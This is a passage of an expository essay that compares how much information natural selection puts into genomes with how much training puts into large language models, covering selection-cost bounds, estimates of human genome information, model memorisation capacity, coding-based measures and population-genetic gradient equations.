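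But much evolution acts on differences that already exist in a population, and adding up their effects describes them surprisingly well. Barton (2022), in *The “New Synthesis”*, reports that artificial selection on almost any trait in a large population produces a steady response for at least hundreds of generations. Most of this response comes from recombination of variants present at the start. Dairy breeders have doubled the yearly improvement in milk yield by adding up the estimated effects of markers across the genome. Barton doubts that the simplest additive model holds over evolutionary timescales, so the evidence supports MacKay's assumption only for shorter periods.

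Worden also gives an example in which a new sense organ requires 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. The chance of getting all 40 bits right at once is about one in a trillion, so the organ has to evolve in steps, say ten steps of 4 bits that each raise fitness by 2%. By chance, one individual in 16 already has the right combination for a step. That combination takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population, and then the next step can begin. The whole organ takes 1,300 generations to evolve, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden sees no way for sex to speed up the spread of a variant that already exists.

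Sex allows many variants to spread together, so selection can add information faster without any single variant spreading faster. Suppose that 100 unrelated variants each start in one individual in 16 and each raise fitness by 2%. With recombination, all of them can spread during the same 130 generations, which adds 400 bits, or about 3 bits per generation. Even when every variant is at 50%, the standard deviation of fitness is only about 10% of the average, and few species would have trouble producing enough offspring for that. Worden's example is slow because the ten steps for that organ have to happen in order, which isn't true of selection in general.

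### Information as distance from neutral evolution

Some of this dispute came from different definitions of information. Worden complains that MacKay never properly defined information, and that counting good positions doesn't measure anything about an organism. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) provides a definition that covers most of the earlier ones.

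Imagine running the evolution of a population many times under identical conditions, with chance events falling differently in each run. Let $\psi(u)$ be the probability of an outcome $u$ with selection, and $\varphi(u)$ its probability under neutral evolution, meaning mutation and drift without selection. The information is

$$D=\sum_u \psi(u)\,\log_2\frac{\psi(u)}{\varphi(u)}.$$

Mathematicians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if selection makes no difference. Unlike the rarity measure, it depends on the whole distribution of possible outcomes, not just the outcome that happened.

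Suppose a gene has two variants that would each have a 50% chance under neutral evolution. The gene carries one bit if selection makes the better variant certain, 0.53 bits if selection raises its chance to 90%, and only 0.007 bits at 55%. A DNA letter carries two bits if selection fixes it when all four letters were equally likely. The measure therefore depends on how repeatable evolution is. A letter that would probably be different if evolution ran again carries little information, even if the organism uses it.

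Hledík and colleagues apply the formula to populations, genotypes and phenotypes. The population-level information $D(X)$ compares the frequencies of all the genotypes in the population. The genotype-level information $D(G)$ compares the genome of one individual drawn at random. The phenotype-level information $D(Z)$ compares a trait, such as body size or the activity of a gene. They are always in the order

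$$D(X)\ \ge\ D(G)\ \ge\ D(Z).$$

A trait cannot carry more information than the genome because selection has a lasting effect on the trait only through the genome. It often carries less because different genomes can produce the same trait. A population can carry more than a single genome because selection can change how varied the population is. For instance, drift tends to leave a small population with only one of two variants, while selection that favours the rarer variant keeps both at about 50%. A genome drawn at random has an even chance of either variant in both cases, so $D(G)$ is zero even though the populations are quite different.

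This ordering makes the definition practical. An upper limit on the information in a population also applies to genomes and traits. When a genome is too complicated to analyse directly, the information in a single trait gives a lower limit for the genome.

Under this definition, Worden is right that MacKay's count does not measure information, but correcting the count does not bring back the speed limit. In the example with 10,000 positions, the share of good positions rises from 50% to 50.4% in the first generation. MacKay would count a gain of 40, but the genome as a whole has gained less than half a bit of genotype-level information. The information grows with the square of the shift, though, reaching 46 bits when 54% of positions are good and 10,000 bits when all of them are. Getting to 10,000 bits takes only a few hundred generations, so the average is still dozens of bits per generation.

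### A ceiling on the gain per generation

Hledík and colleagues prove that the population-level information can grow in one generation by at most

$$\Delta D(X)\ \le\ kN\langle C\rangle .$$

Here $N$ is the population size, $k$ is the number of parents that selection picks for each offspring (one in asexual species and usually two in sexual ones), and $\langle C\rangle$ is the average cost of selection in bits. For a particular population, the cost is

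$$C=\sum_g x_g\,w_g\,\log_2 w_g,$$

where $x_g$ is the share of individuals with genotype $g$ and $w_g$ is their fitness relative to the average. If everyone is equally fit, the cost is zero. If half the population is 10% fitter than average and half is 10% less fit, the cost is 0.007 bits. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, the cost is one bit.

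The factor $kN$ is the number of parents drawn each generation, since each of the $N$ offspring needs $k$ parents. Under neutral evolution, each parent is drawn at random from the population, and selection biases each draw by $C$ bits. Because the next generation comes from these $kN$ draws, it can differ from neutral evolution by at most $kNC$ bits.

A sexual population of 10,000 with a cost of 0.1 bits can therefore gain no more than

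$$2\times 10{,}000\times 0.1=2{,}000\ \text{bits per generation}.$$

A cost of 0.1 bits corresponds to a standard deviation in fitness of roughly 37% of the average. The ceiling is about a thousand times higher than the limit of a few bits that Worden defends.

Hledík and colleagues calculate that, with a cost of only 0.03 bits, such a population could in principle gain 6 × 10<sup>8</sup> bits, or 10% of the human genome's capacity, in about a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore wasteful, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains. The result removes the theoretical reason to believe that a mammal can gain only a few bits per generation, but it does not show how many bits our ancestors actually gained.

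### Why weak selection on many genes is cheap

The older limits came from models in which the population is so large that chance plays no part and the better variant always takes over. In one of Hledík and colleagues' examples, a new variant appears in one member of a population of 100. Drift alone gives it a 1% chance of taking over. Its success is certain within one generation only if no other individual reproduces. The information gained is then log<sub>2</sub> 100, or 6.6 bits, and the cost of selection is also 6.6 bits, so each bit of cost yields one bit of information. With very weak selection, each bit of cost can yield up to 100 bits of information, although any one variant then gains only a tiny amount.

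Strong selection is wasteful because it uses large differences in fitness to make a favoured variant spread much faster than it would by drift. The information that remains at the end depends only on which variant took over. Weak selection slightly changes the odds of a variant taking over, and drift causes most of the change in its frequency. When many genes affect one trait, these small changes in the odds can add up to a large and reliable change in the trait.

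Recombination is essential to this. According to Barton, the possible rate of gain rises in proportion to the effective population size in sexual species, but only with its logarithm in asexual ones. The effective population size is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. If it grows from 10,000 to a million, the possible rate rises a hundredfold in sexual species but only by half in asexual ones. Each birth or death can provide separate evidence about which genes are good, but without recombination, genes in the same genome become more or less common together. In *Precision of adaptation*, a talk for computer scientists, Watkins also concludes that sexual evolution has a much higher capacity, and adds that using it requires spreading the information across many genes.

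Barton gives two more reasons why small changes help. A large random change is more likely to disrupt something that works, and strong selection can trap a population on a solution that no single change improves, even though better ones exist. The formula for the ceiling includes neither effect, because it counts information regardless of how useful it is.

### Keeping information against mutation

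Mutation keeps damaging the information already in a genome, so some selection is needed just to maintain it. In a simulation of one gene by Hledík and colleagues, the information rises and then levels off. After that, selection is still needed in every generation, but it maintains the information instead of adding to it. The total in a genome therefore can't be calculated by multiplying the yearly gain by the time available.

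*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007) is the best-known attempt to calculate the most information a mammal's genome can keep. Yudkowsky started from Worden's limit and put the selection on mammals at roughly one bit per generation. He added the rule biologists call "one mutation, one death". A very harmful mutation kills its first carrier, while a mildly harmful one spreads to many individuals before it kills one of them. Each harmful mutation therefore causes one death on average, so every useful DNA letter needs the same amount of selection to protect it. Because mammals miscopy about one letter in 10<sup>8</sup> per generation, Yudkowsky concluded that one bit of selection could protect about 10<sup>8</sup> letters, which is 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> bits, or 25 megabytes.

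He then wrote a simulation to check the argument, but the results did not match it. Each pair of parents had four children, and the fitter half of the population survived. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, rewrote the program and found that the information the population could keep grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, not with its inverse. For a rate of one in 10<sup>8</sup>, the inverse square is 10<sup>16</sup>, over a million times the length of the human genome.

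A summary on the forum LessWrong traces the error to how the number of mutations removed is inferred from the number of deaths. Even if removing each mutation requires a death, one death can remove many mutations, because the individuals that die tend to carry more mutations than average. Suppose the average genome has 10,000 harmful mutations. With random mating, the standard deviation is about 100, and the half of the population with the fewest mutations has about 80 fewer than average. Removing the other half can therefore offset about 80 new mutations per genome in each generation, whereas Yudkowsky's bound allowed for one.

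In the simulation, selection always removed exactly the worst half, which never happens in nature, so the result does not show that mammals keep more than 25 megabytes. Yudkowsky said the simulation might contain a bug or unrealistic assumptions, but he later added a note that his attempt to calculate a specific bound had failed and advised readers not to cite it. He suggested citing the biologist George Williams, who argued in 1966 that most selection maintains existing information, and the Human Genome Project's finding of fewer than 25,000 protein-coding genes. He still believed that a gain of around one bit per generation fits the observed pace of evolution.

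Hledík and colleagues' formulas explain why the bound came out so low. Let $\mu$ be the mutation rate at each position. For a gene with two variants under strong selection, each bit of cost per generation can maintain about $\ln 2/\mu$ bits. Under weak selection with recombination, it can maintain up to

$$\frac{N}{\mu\,(1+4N\mu)}\ \text{bits}.$$

With a mutation rate of one in 10<sup>8</sup> and a population of 10,000, strong selection maintains about 7 × 10<sup>7</sup> bits, the same order of magnitude as Yudkowsky's bound. Weak selection could maintain about 10<sup>12</sup> bits, far more than a human genome can hold.

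Hledík and colleagues tested the weak-selection formula in a simulated population of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes. Each gene had a better variant, which raised fitness by 1%, and a worse one. Every offspring received each gene at random from one of two parents, and each gene then had a one in 2,000 chance of mutating to its other variant. The first genomes were random, with about 500 better variants each. Once the population had settled down, maintaining 88 bits of phenotype-level information through selection took 0.0012 bits per generation. By the strong-selection formula, it would have taken about 50 times as much.

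Each gene in the simulation carried only 0.088 bits, which means the better variant was present about 67% of the time instead of 50%. It would be hard to tell from a single gene that selection was acting on it. But the average genome had about 670 better variants, 11 standard deviations above the neutral average. An organism can evidently be well adapted even though chance strongly influences every one of its genes.

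In real genomes, genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so selection on one interferes with selection on its neighbours. In simulations with 10,000 genes, Hledík and colleagues found that populations without recombination maintained less information for any given amount of selection. Very strong selection also caused interference in populations with recombination. Watkins had earlier shown that an asexual population cannot maintain more than about $\ln(N)/\mu$ bits, however much selection it undergoes. Nobody has proven such a limit for sexual species, and Hledík and colleagues call the question open.

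### How much the human genome holds

The only firm upper limit on the information selection has put into the human genome is the genome's capacity, about 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits for its 3 billion letters. The actual amount is probably much lower, because much of the sequence is to some degree random. Biochemists have found activity across large parts of the genome, but DNA can be active in a cell without selection having shaped it.

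Lower figures usually come from counting only the letters under purifying selection, where a change tends to reduce fitness. Peck and Waxman put these at 7% of the genome or more in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025). At two bits per letter, 7% is 49 megabytes, enough to store the text of about 80 English books. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated the share at 8.2% in 2014, and the Zoonomia project, which compared 240 mammal species, put it at 10.7% or more in 2023. Hledík and colleagues put the share under detectable selection below 15%.

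| Basis of the figure | Bits | Megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Every letter at two bits | 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 750 |
| 15% of letters at two bits | 9 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 110 |
| 7% of letters at two bits | 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 49 |
| Yudkowsky's abandoned bound | 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 25 |
| Kimura's estimate for the period since the early Cambrian | 1 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 12.5 |

Even 7% of the genome is about 210 million letters, twice as many as Yudkowsky's bound allowed. That is further evidence against his calculation, but the number of selected letters doesn't translate directly into information. Peck and Waxman present the count of 49 megabytes as naive, and they use the NK model, a standard model of how genes interact, to show how wrong such a count can be. In their example, a population starts with a random genome of 5 million letters and accepts one beneficial mutation after another until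 no single change would help. Every letter is then under purifying selection, so counting them at two bits each gives 10 million bits.

If the letters act independently, that figure is right, because selection has put the best letter in every position. But if the effect of each letter depends on all the others, the population stops improving after only about 17 beneficial mutations, and the rest of the genome is as random as it was at the start. Listing those 17 changes would take only about 400 bits. Real genes interact with some other genes but not all of them, so the true figure should be between these extremes. Peck and Waxman propose a different measure, based on how much the theory of natural selection reduces our uncertainty about an organism once we know how fit each possible type would be. This measure can use observable traits instead of DNA, which avoids the problem of counting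 letters.

Counting also gives too high a figure where several sequences would do the same job. Many changes in a gene leave its protein the same, so selection has not chosen one letter out of four at every position. But the count also leaves out selection too weak to detect at a single letter. Barton simulated 10,000 individuals in which 1,000 genes affected one trait, then moved the best value for that trait by about 12 standard deviations. The population adapted within 50 generations. Seven variants with sizeable effects eventually took over, but they accounted for less than 40% of the change. The rest came from small shifts in frequency at many other genes. A search for individual letters under strong selection would miss most of that adaptation.

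The best current count for the human genome is therefore 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> to 9 × 10<sup>8</sup> bits, below a ceiling of 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits. The count could be too high because of interactions and interchangeable sequences, or too low because of weak selection on the rest of the genome. Nobody has measured how far these errors cancel out.

The total across all species is much less certain. Adding up their genomes would count shared information many times, since humans and chimpanzees, for instance, inherited most of theirs from a common ancestor. A single genome can also be a poor guide to its species. Barton notes that a bacterial species may have many more genes in total than any one member carries. If ten million species each had a thousand bits of selected information found in no other species, those bits would add up to 10<sup>10</sup>. With a million bits each, the sum would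 be 10<sup>13</sup>. Biologists do not yet know which figure is closer.

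## How much information training puts into a model

The 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro take up 3.2 terabytes when stored at 16 bits each, over 4,000 times the 750 megabytes of a human genome stored at two bits per letter. But the file was just as large before training, when it held random numbers. To estimate how much information training adds, researchers have measured how much a model can memorise, how unlikely its parameter values would be by chance, and how short a code could reproduce the model. Their estimates range from under 1 bit per parameter to about 39, largely because the methods measure different things.

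### How much a model can memorise

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token takes 11 bits to write down and a whole string takes 64 × 11 = 704. One random string doesn't help predict another, so a model can beat chance only by memorising. If a trained model gives every correct token in a string a probability of one half, someone who has the model needs only one more bit per token, or 64 bits, to write the string down. The model must therefore hold the other 640.

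Adding up these savings over all the strings gives the total memorised. The models memorised small sets of strings completely, but as the sets grew, the total levelled off. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, it levelled off at 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. Across models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their capacity may be higher, since gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the strings.

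The number of bits stored per parameter depends on the task. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which came from training models on made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies Morris and colleagues' method to random labels instead of random strings, and finds only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter.

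### From small models to a trillion parameters

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 3.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. A human genome can hold at most about 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, so the model's capacity is about 600 times as large. The same calculation puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro's capacity at about 960 times the genome's.

This assumes that the rate holds in a model 50,000 times larger than the largest one Morris and colleagues used to measure capacity. The rate was fairly steady over the 200-fold range of model sizes they tested, which is some reason to trust it, but the untested range is far wider. A second assumption is that a design like DeepSeek's, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, stores as much per parameter as the simpler models in the experiment.

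Even if the capacity estimate is right, a model may not fill its capacity during training. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on batches of 2,048 strings, so a model learning 36,000 strings saw each one about 57,000 times. Large models usually see most of their text once or a few times. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database. The factor of 600 therefore compares only the capacities of a model and a genome, not how much information each contains.

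### The chance of drawing the weights at random

The rarity measure suggests another way to count, based on how likely a model with random weights is to be as good as the trained one. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) come closest to estimating this in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They consider Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, and draw weights from the random distribution used to start its training. They estimate the chance of getting a model that behaves almost exactly like the trained one at one in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>. That is 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits per parameter.

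They treat each possible setting of the weights as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and estimate the size of the region around the trained model in which behaviour barely changes. They start at the trained weights and move in a random direction until the model's predictions differ from the original ones by 0.01 on average, on the natural-log scale used for the loss. The distance moved is the radius $r$ in that direction. With $n$ parameters, the region's volume is proportional to the average of $r^n$ over all directions. They convert volume into probability by giving more weight to the parts of the region where the starting distribution is denser.

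The exponent makes this average hard to estimate. With 31 million parameters, a direction in which the region extends 1% further counts 10<sup>134,000</sup> times as much. A few rare directions therefore account for almost all of the volume, and a sample of a hundred or a thousand directions will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling more often from directions in which the weights can change a lot without affecting behaviour, then correcting for the extra sampling. The corrected average is right in principle, and by a general theorem it has at most a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the true volume a millionfold. But it can easily be far too low, which makes the number of bits too high. Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

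The choice of baseline also raises the number. Random starting values follow a bell curve around zero, so values far from zero are rare. A weight that training moves to five standard deviations from zero therefore adds 18 bits more than a weight near zero that needs the same precision. The cutoff has a smaller effect. In the tests on Pythia, a cutoff ten times looser would have lowered the result by about 1.7 bits per parameter.

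A figure of 39 bits per parameter seems too high to be a count of what the model learned. A full-precision parameter takes up only 32 bits, and engineers can usually round the weights of large models to 4 bits each with little loss in performance.

The estimate is also narrower than the rarity measure, because it counts only models that behave like Pythia 31M and leaves out those that predict text equally well in some other way. Counting all of them would lower the score by an unknown amount. In another experiment, Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers, also training one of them to do badly on a particular set of images. The classifier trained this way fitted its ordinary training images well but was worse on new ones, and it ended up in a smaller region. By this count it contains more bits than the better classifier, so the count can't measure how well optimised a model is for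 new data.

### Code length

A third approach is to look for the shortest message from which someone else could rebuild the model. Prequential coding avoids the waste of sending the weights. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender uses the model's predictions to compress the first batch of text, and then both train their copies on that batch. The model now predicts a little better, so the next batch takes fewer bits. By the end, the receiver has the whole text and the trained model. The length of the message is the total loss over the run, converted to bits.

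Most of that message, however, encodes the text. If a model with 100 million parameters trains on 2 billion tokens at an average loss of 5 bits, the message is 10<sup>10</sup> bits long. That is 100 bits per parameter, three times the size of the weights at full precision. A common shortcut subtracts the bits that the finished model would still need to encode the text, which leaves the area between the loss curve and its final level. This estimates the information in the model, but nobody could rebuild the model from a message of that length.

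*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid sending the text. A student model generates numbered batches of text. A teacher model trained on real text picks one of them, so that its choices have the same distribution as text it would generate itself. The student trains on that batch and the process repeats. The receiver can recreate the batches by running the student with the same random numbers, so the message only needs to contain the number of each chosen batch.

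The number of bits needed depends on how much the two models disagree. Suppose the next word is either "rain" or "sun". If the student gives "rain" a 50% chance and the teacher gives it 90%, the choice takes about 0.53 bits. If the teacher gives it 55%, the choice takes 0.007 bits, although the word itself is almost as unpredictable as a coin toss. The numbers are the same for a gene with two variants, because Hledík and colleagues use the same formula for genetic information. The teacher's probabilities correspond to those under evolution with selection, and the student's to those under neutral evolution.

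In tests on models with 100 million parameters, the code used ten to a hundred times fewer bits per token than prequential coding. For language models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computation efficiently, the whole code took about 1 bit per parameter. Larger models took fewer bits per parameter.

Qiu and colleagues also compared models of different sizes at the same loss. Code length fell as the number of parameters rose a hundredfold, so ranking the models by parameter count would give the opposite order. Larger models learn more from each token, so they need less guidance from the teacher to reach a given loss.

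These lengths are upper limits on the information in a model, since a shorter code may exist. Qiu and colleagues point out that their code can only get longer during training, even when the model forgets things it learned. Strictly, the code describes the student, which closely imitates a normally trained model but isn't identical to it.

### How much of the weights is redundant

Quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer possible values, gives a rough check. Qiu and colleagues report that the best methods store large language models in 4 bits per parameter or less, with only a minor loss in performance. At 4 bits, the file is a quarter of the size of a 16-bit original. Morris and colleagues mention models that stay useful at under 2 bits per parameter. Pruning, which removes weights entirely, also shows that a network often needs only a small fraction of them.

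Extra precision adds little storage capacity. When Morris and colleagues trained their models with 32 bits per parameter instead of 16, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Quantisation can't show how much a model has learned, however. A billion-parameter model trained on a handful of sentences would contain very little information, but its weights would still need a few bits each to work properly. Code length avoids this problem because it tracks the learning process instead of the finished weights. If 1 bit per parameter is right, about 94% of a 16-bit file is redundant. The table applies each rate to a trillion parameters.

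| Basis | Bits per parameter | Bits in 10<sup>12</sup> parameters | Multiple of one genome's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size at 16-bit precision | 16 | 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 2,700 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 4 | 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 670 |
| Memorised random strings | 3.6 | 3.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 600 |
| Memorised made-up facts | 2 | 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 330 |
| Code length | about 1 | 1 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 170 |
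| Memorised random labels | 0.8 | 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 130 |

The table omits Pythia's 39 bits per parameter because that figure depends heavily on the baseline and probably overstates the rarity. At each of the other rates, a trillion-parameter model has over a hundred times the capacity of a human genome.

### Separating structure from noise

Much of the information in a record can be random detail. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone writes down 1,000 tosses. The record can be compressed to about 470 bits, and almost all of them describe which tosses came up tails. The only pattern is the coin's bias, which takes only a few bits to describe. In 1988 Moshe Koppel introduced a measure of the pattern alone, called sophistication. An object's sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest description of a set in which the object would be a typical random member.

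Sophistication has little practical use. A theorem by Gregory Chaitin implies that nobody can prove that any particular object has more than a certain amount of it, often no more than a few thousand bits. The definition also allows unlimited computation, so many complicated things count as simple. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started with only the rules and a learning procedure. Both are short, so by this definition the trained program contains almost no information, even though it plays better than any human.

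Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, solve this by limiting the computation. Given some data $X$ and a time limit $T$, they look for the program $P$ that makes the following total as small as possible:

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

Here $|P|$ is the length in bits of a program that must run within the time limit, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's predictions. The program's length is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn. The other term measures what still looks random to that observer.

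One test of the idea used rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. Language models had to predict how a row would look after 48 steps. Under one rule, the models soon predicted perfectly, so there was little structure to learn. Under another, they never did better than guessing. Under a third, their predictions kept improving throughout training, and the epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short, so the amount of structure a model can learn depends on more than the length of the program that produced the data.

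Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from loss curves or requential codes. They compared web text, chess games and small images, using models of up to 160 million parameters. Text had the most structure and images the least, but structure was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three. Over 99% of the information in the images was random detail.

A model can store more information than another and still have a higher loss on its training task. When Finzi and colleagues put the final position of each chess game before the moves instead of after them, the models had a higher loss but learned more structure. After further training, these models solved chess puzzles about as well as models given the moves first, and judged more accurately which side was ahead.

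For much larger runs, Finzi and colleagues derive a formula from the way loss usually falls as training data grows. Suppose part of the loss shrinks in proportion to $D^{-\beta}$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens. For a very large model, the area under the loss curve and above its final level is then

$$S = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}\,D^{1-\beta},$$

where $D_0$ is a constant for the type of data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published values for text in 2022, with $\beta$ = 0.28 and $D_0^{\beta}$ = 411. For the 33 trillion tokens of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training run, the formula gives 8.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> on the natural-log scale, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. That is 0.8 bits per parameter, close to the rate from requential coding, and about 1.5% of the total information in the text.

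The agreement between the two figures is encouraging, but they are not independent, since both come from how fast models learn. The formula also extrapolates from much smaller runs, and Finzi and colleagues find that estimates from loss curves are typically several times larger than those from requential codes. The true figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro could well be a few hundred billion bits.

### Stored text or optimisation?

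Filling a one-terabyte hard disk does not make it highly optimised, even though it then holds 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, more than twice the capacity of a trillion-parameter model. The models that memorised random strings also filled up with information during training, but they became no better at predicting new random strings.

Models trained on large amounts of ordinary text have too little capacity to work this way. At 3.6 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro could store 0.17 bits for each token it trained on. At the loss of about 1.7 reported for Instella-MoE, each token contains about 2.5 bits that a trained model can't predict. At that loss, DeepSeek-V4-Pro could memorise at most about 7% of the unpredictable information, even if it stored nothing else.

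Morris and colleagues saw the change from memorising to generalising in models trained on web text. Once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model began to predict unseen text better and held less information about individual passages. With enough training text, the models could reproduce passages from it only about as often as passages they had never seen. However, the researchers had carefully removed duplicates. Real training sets contain some passages many times, and models are more likely to memorise those.

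Memorising can still be a form of optimisation, since a model that has memorised the capital of Chad will predict many new sentences better. A piece of information counts as optimisation if removing it would raise the loss on text outside the training set. Biologists apply a similar test to genomes when they count only the letters where a change tends to reduce fitness.

This allows a fairer comparison than the factor of 600. A trillion-parameter model probably contains up to about 10<sup>12</sup> bits of learned structure, while counting the selected letters in the human genome gives 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> to 9 × 10<sup>8</sup> bits. The ratio is between 1,100 and 2,500. Both numbers are uncertain, and the model's code length is only an upper limit. But the genome would come out ahead only if someone found a code for the model about a thousand times shorter than the best current one, or showed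 that biologists have missed most of the information in the genome. If "more optimised" means holding more information, a model of this size is very probably more optimised than a single human genome.

### What one piece of feedback is worth

A model learns only a little structure from each token, but it trains on so many tokens that the total is large. If it gains 1 bit per parameter from 20 tokens per parameter, it absorbs an average of 0.05 bits from each token. That is about 2% of the 2.5 bits of surprise in a typical token late in training. The rest is mostly detail that won't help predict other text.

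Reinforcement learning provides much less information. If a model writes an answer and receives only a pass or a fail, the result carries at most one bit on average, reached when both outcomes are equally likely. If the model passes 10% of the time, the average is 0.47 bits, and at 1% it is 0.08. The answer may be thousands of tokens long, but the model generated those tokens, so they add no outside information. Someone with the starting model, the tasks and the random numbers used in training could reproduce the whole run from the list of passes and fails. A million such episodes can therefore add at most a million bits beyond what is in the tasks, about a millionth of what pretraining adds to a large model.

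According to Hledík and colleagues, natural selection can add at most 2,000 bits of information per generation in a sexual population of 10,000, which works out to 0.2 bits per birth. The actual gain may be far smaller.

| Event | Information in bits |
|---|---|
| One token in pretraining | about 0.05 absorbed, on average |
| One pass-or-fail episode, 50% success | at most 1 |
| One pass-or-fail episode, 1% success | at most 0.08 on average |
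| One birth, with a selection cost of 0.1 bits | at most 0.2 |
| One generation of 10,000 individuals | at most 2,000 |
| One reinforcement-learning step with 4,000 episodes | at most 4,000 |
| One pretraining step with 94.4 million tokens | about 4.7 million absorbed, on average |

A single token provides no more information than a birth or an episode, but one training step can use tens of millions of tokens. At the rate in the table, a thousand of DeepSeek's largest batches would add 4.7 billion bits, most of a human genome's capacity. A thousand generations at the ceiling would add 2 million bits. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of batches with generations therefore holds up for pretraining.

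The gap in information almost disappears in reinforcement learning, although the training still uses gradient descent. A step with 4,000 pass-or-fail episodes can provide about as much information as a generation of 10,000 animals. The gap therefore comes mainly from predicting text that people have already written, and much less from gradient descent. Some later training also provides feedback on every token, as when DeepSeek trained its final model to match the outputs of specialist models.

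A few bits can change a model's behaviour a lot. If a base model can already write in a thousand styles, choosing the most useful one takes only about 10 bits, but users would notice the difference immediately. AlphaZero is a more extreme case, because the outcome of every game follows from the rules and its own moves. Finzi and colleagues argue that computation can create information for an observer who could not have worked out the results. The limit on bits per episode therefore applies to what a model can learn from outside, and a long enough calculation can still turn a little feedback into a great deal of skill.

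## Gradient steps against mutation and selection

The number of bits in a piece of feedback limits how much a process can learn from it. Search strength, the improvement gained per step or per evaluation, measures how well the process uses those bits. People usually mean search strength when they say that gradient descent optimises harder than natural selection. Selection also moves a population along a gradient, so in this respect the two processes are more alike than they look. The main difference is how much work it takes to find the gradient's direction.

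### Fisher, Price and Lande

In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher showed that selection raises a population's mean fitness at a rate equal to the variance in fitness among its members. Let $p_i$ be the share of type $i$, $f_i$ its growth rate and $F$ the mean growth rate. A type's share grows if the type does better than the mean:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i\,(f_i-F).$$

Multiplying each change by $f_i$ and adding them up gives the change in the mean, which simplifies to

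$$\frac{dF}{dt}=\sum_i p_i\,(f_i-F)^2.$$

The right-hand side is the variance in fitness. If half of a population grows 1% faster per generation than the other half, each half differs from the mean by 0.005. The variance is 0.000025, and mean fitness rises by that much in a generation. If only 1% of the population has the faster-growing variant, the rise is about 25 times smaller. The theorem describes only the effect of selection, and harmful mutations or a worsening climate can lower fitness as fast as selection raises it.

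George Price published a more general equation in 1970. Let $z$ be any trait and $w$ an individual's fitness divided by the average. If offspring resemble their parents on average, the mean of the trait changes by

$$\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{cov}(w,z).$$

Suppose half the birds on an island have 10 mm beaks, half have 12 mm beaks, and the long-beaked birds leave 10% more offspring. The average beak length then rises from 11 mm to 11.048 mm in one generation.

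In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) writes this change as the variance of the trait times the slope of the line that best predicts relative fitness from the trait. In the example, the variance is 1 and the slope is 0.048 per millimetre. If the beaks were 9 mm and 13 mm long and each extra millimetre still added the same amount to relative fitness, the variance would be 4 and the average length would rise four times as fast. The variance acts like the step size in gradient descent.

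Russell Lande's equation from the 1970s covers many traits at once:

$$\Delta\bar z=G\,\nabla\ln\bar W.$$

Here $\nabla\ln\bar W$ contains one slope per trait, the rate at which the logarithm of mean fitness changes with that trait's average. $G$ is a table of the traits' heritable variances and covariances. This is gradient ascent, except that each direction has its own step size and selection on one trait can also change another. Suppose arm length and leg length each have a variance of 1 and, because many of the same genes affect both, a covariance of 0.8. The slope is 0.1 for leg length, which favours longer legs, and −0.05 for arm length, which favours shorter arms. Arm length then changes by 0.8 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.05 = 0.03, so arms get longer even though selection favours shorter ones.

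The gradient in training is the slope of the loss at a single setting of the parameters. A population is spread over many genomes and responds to the slope of their average fitness. Grimmer points out that this averaging smooths away small bumps in the fitness landscape, which could stop a search that used only the slope at one point.

### Selection as a natural gradient

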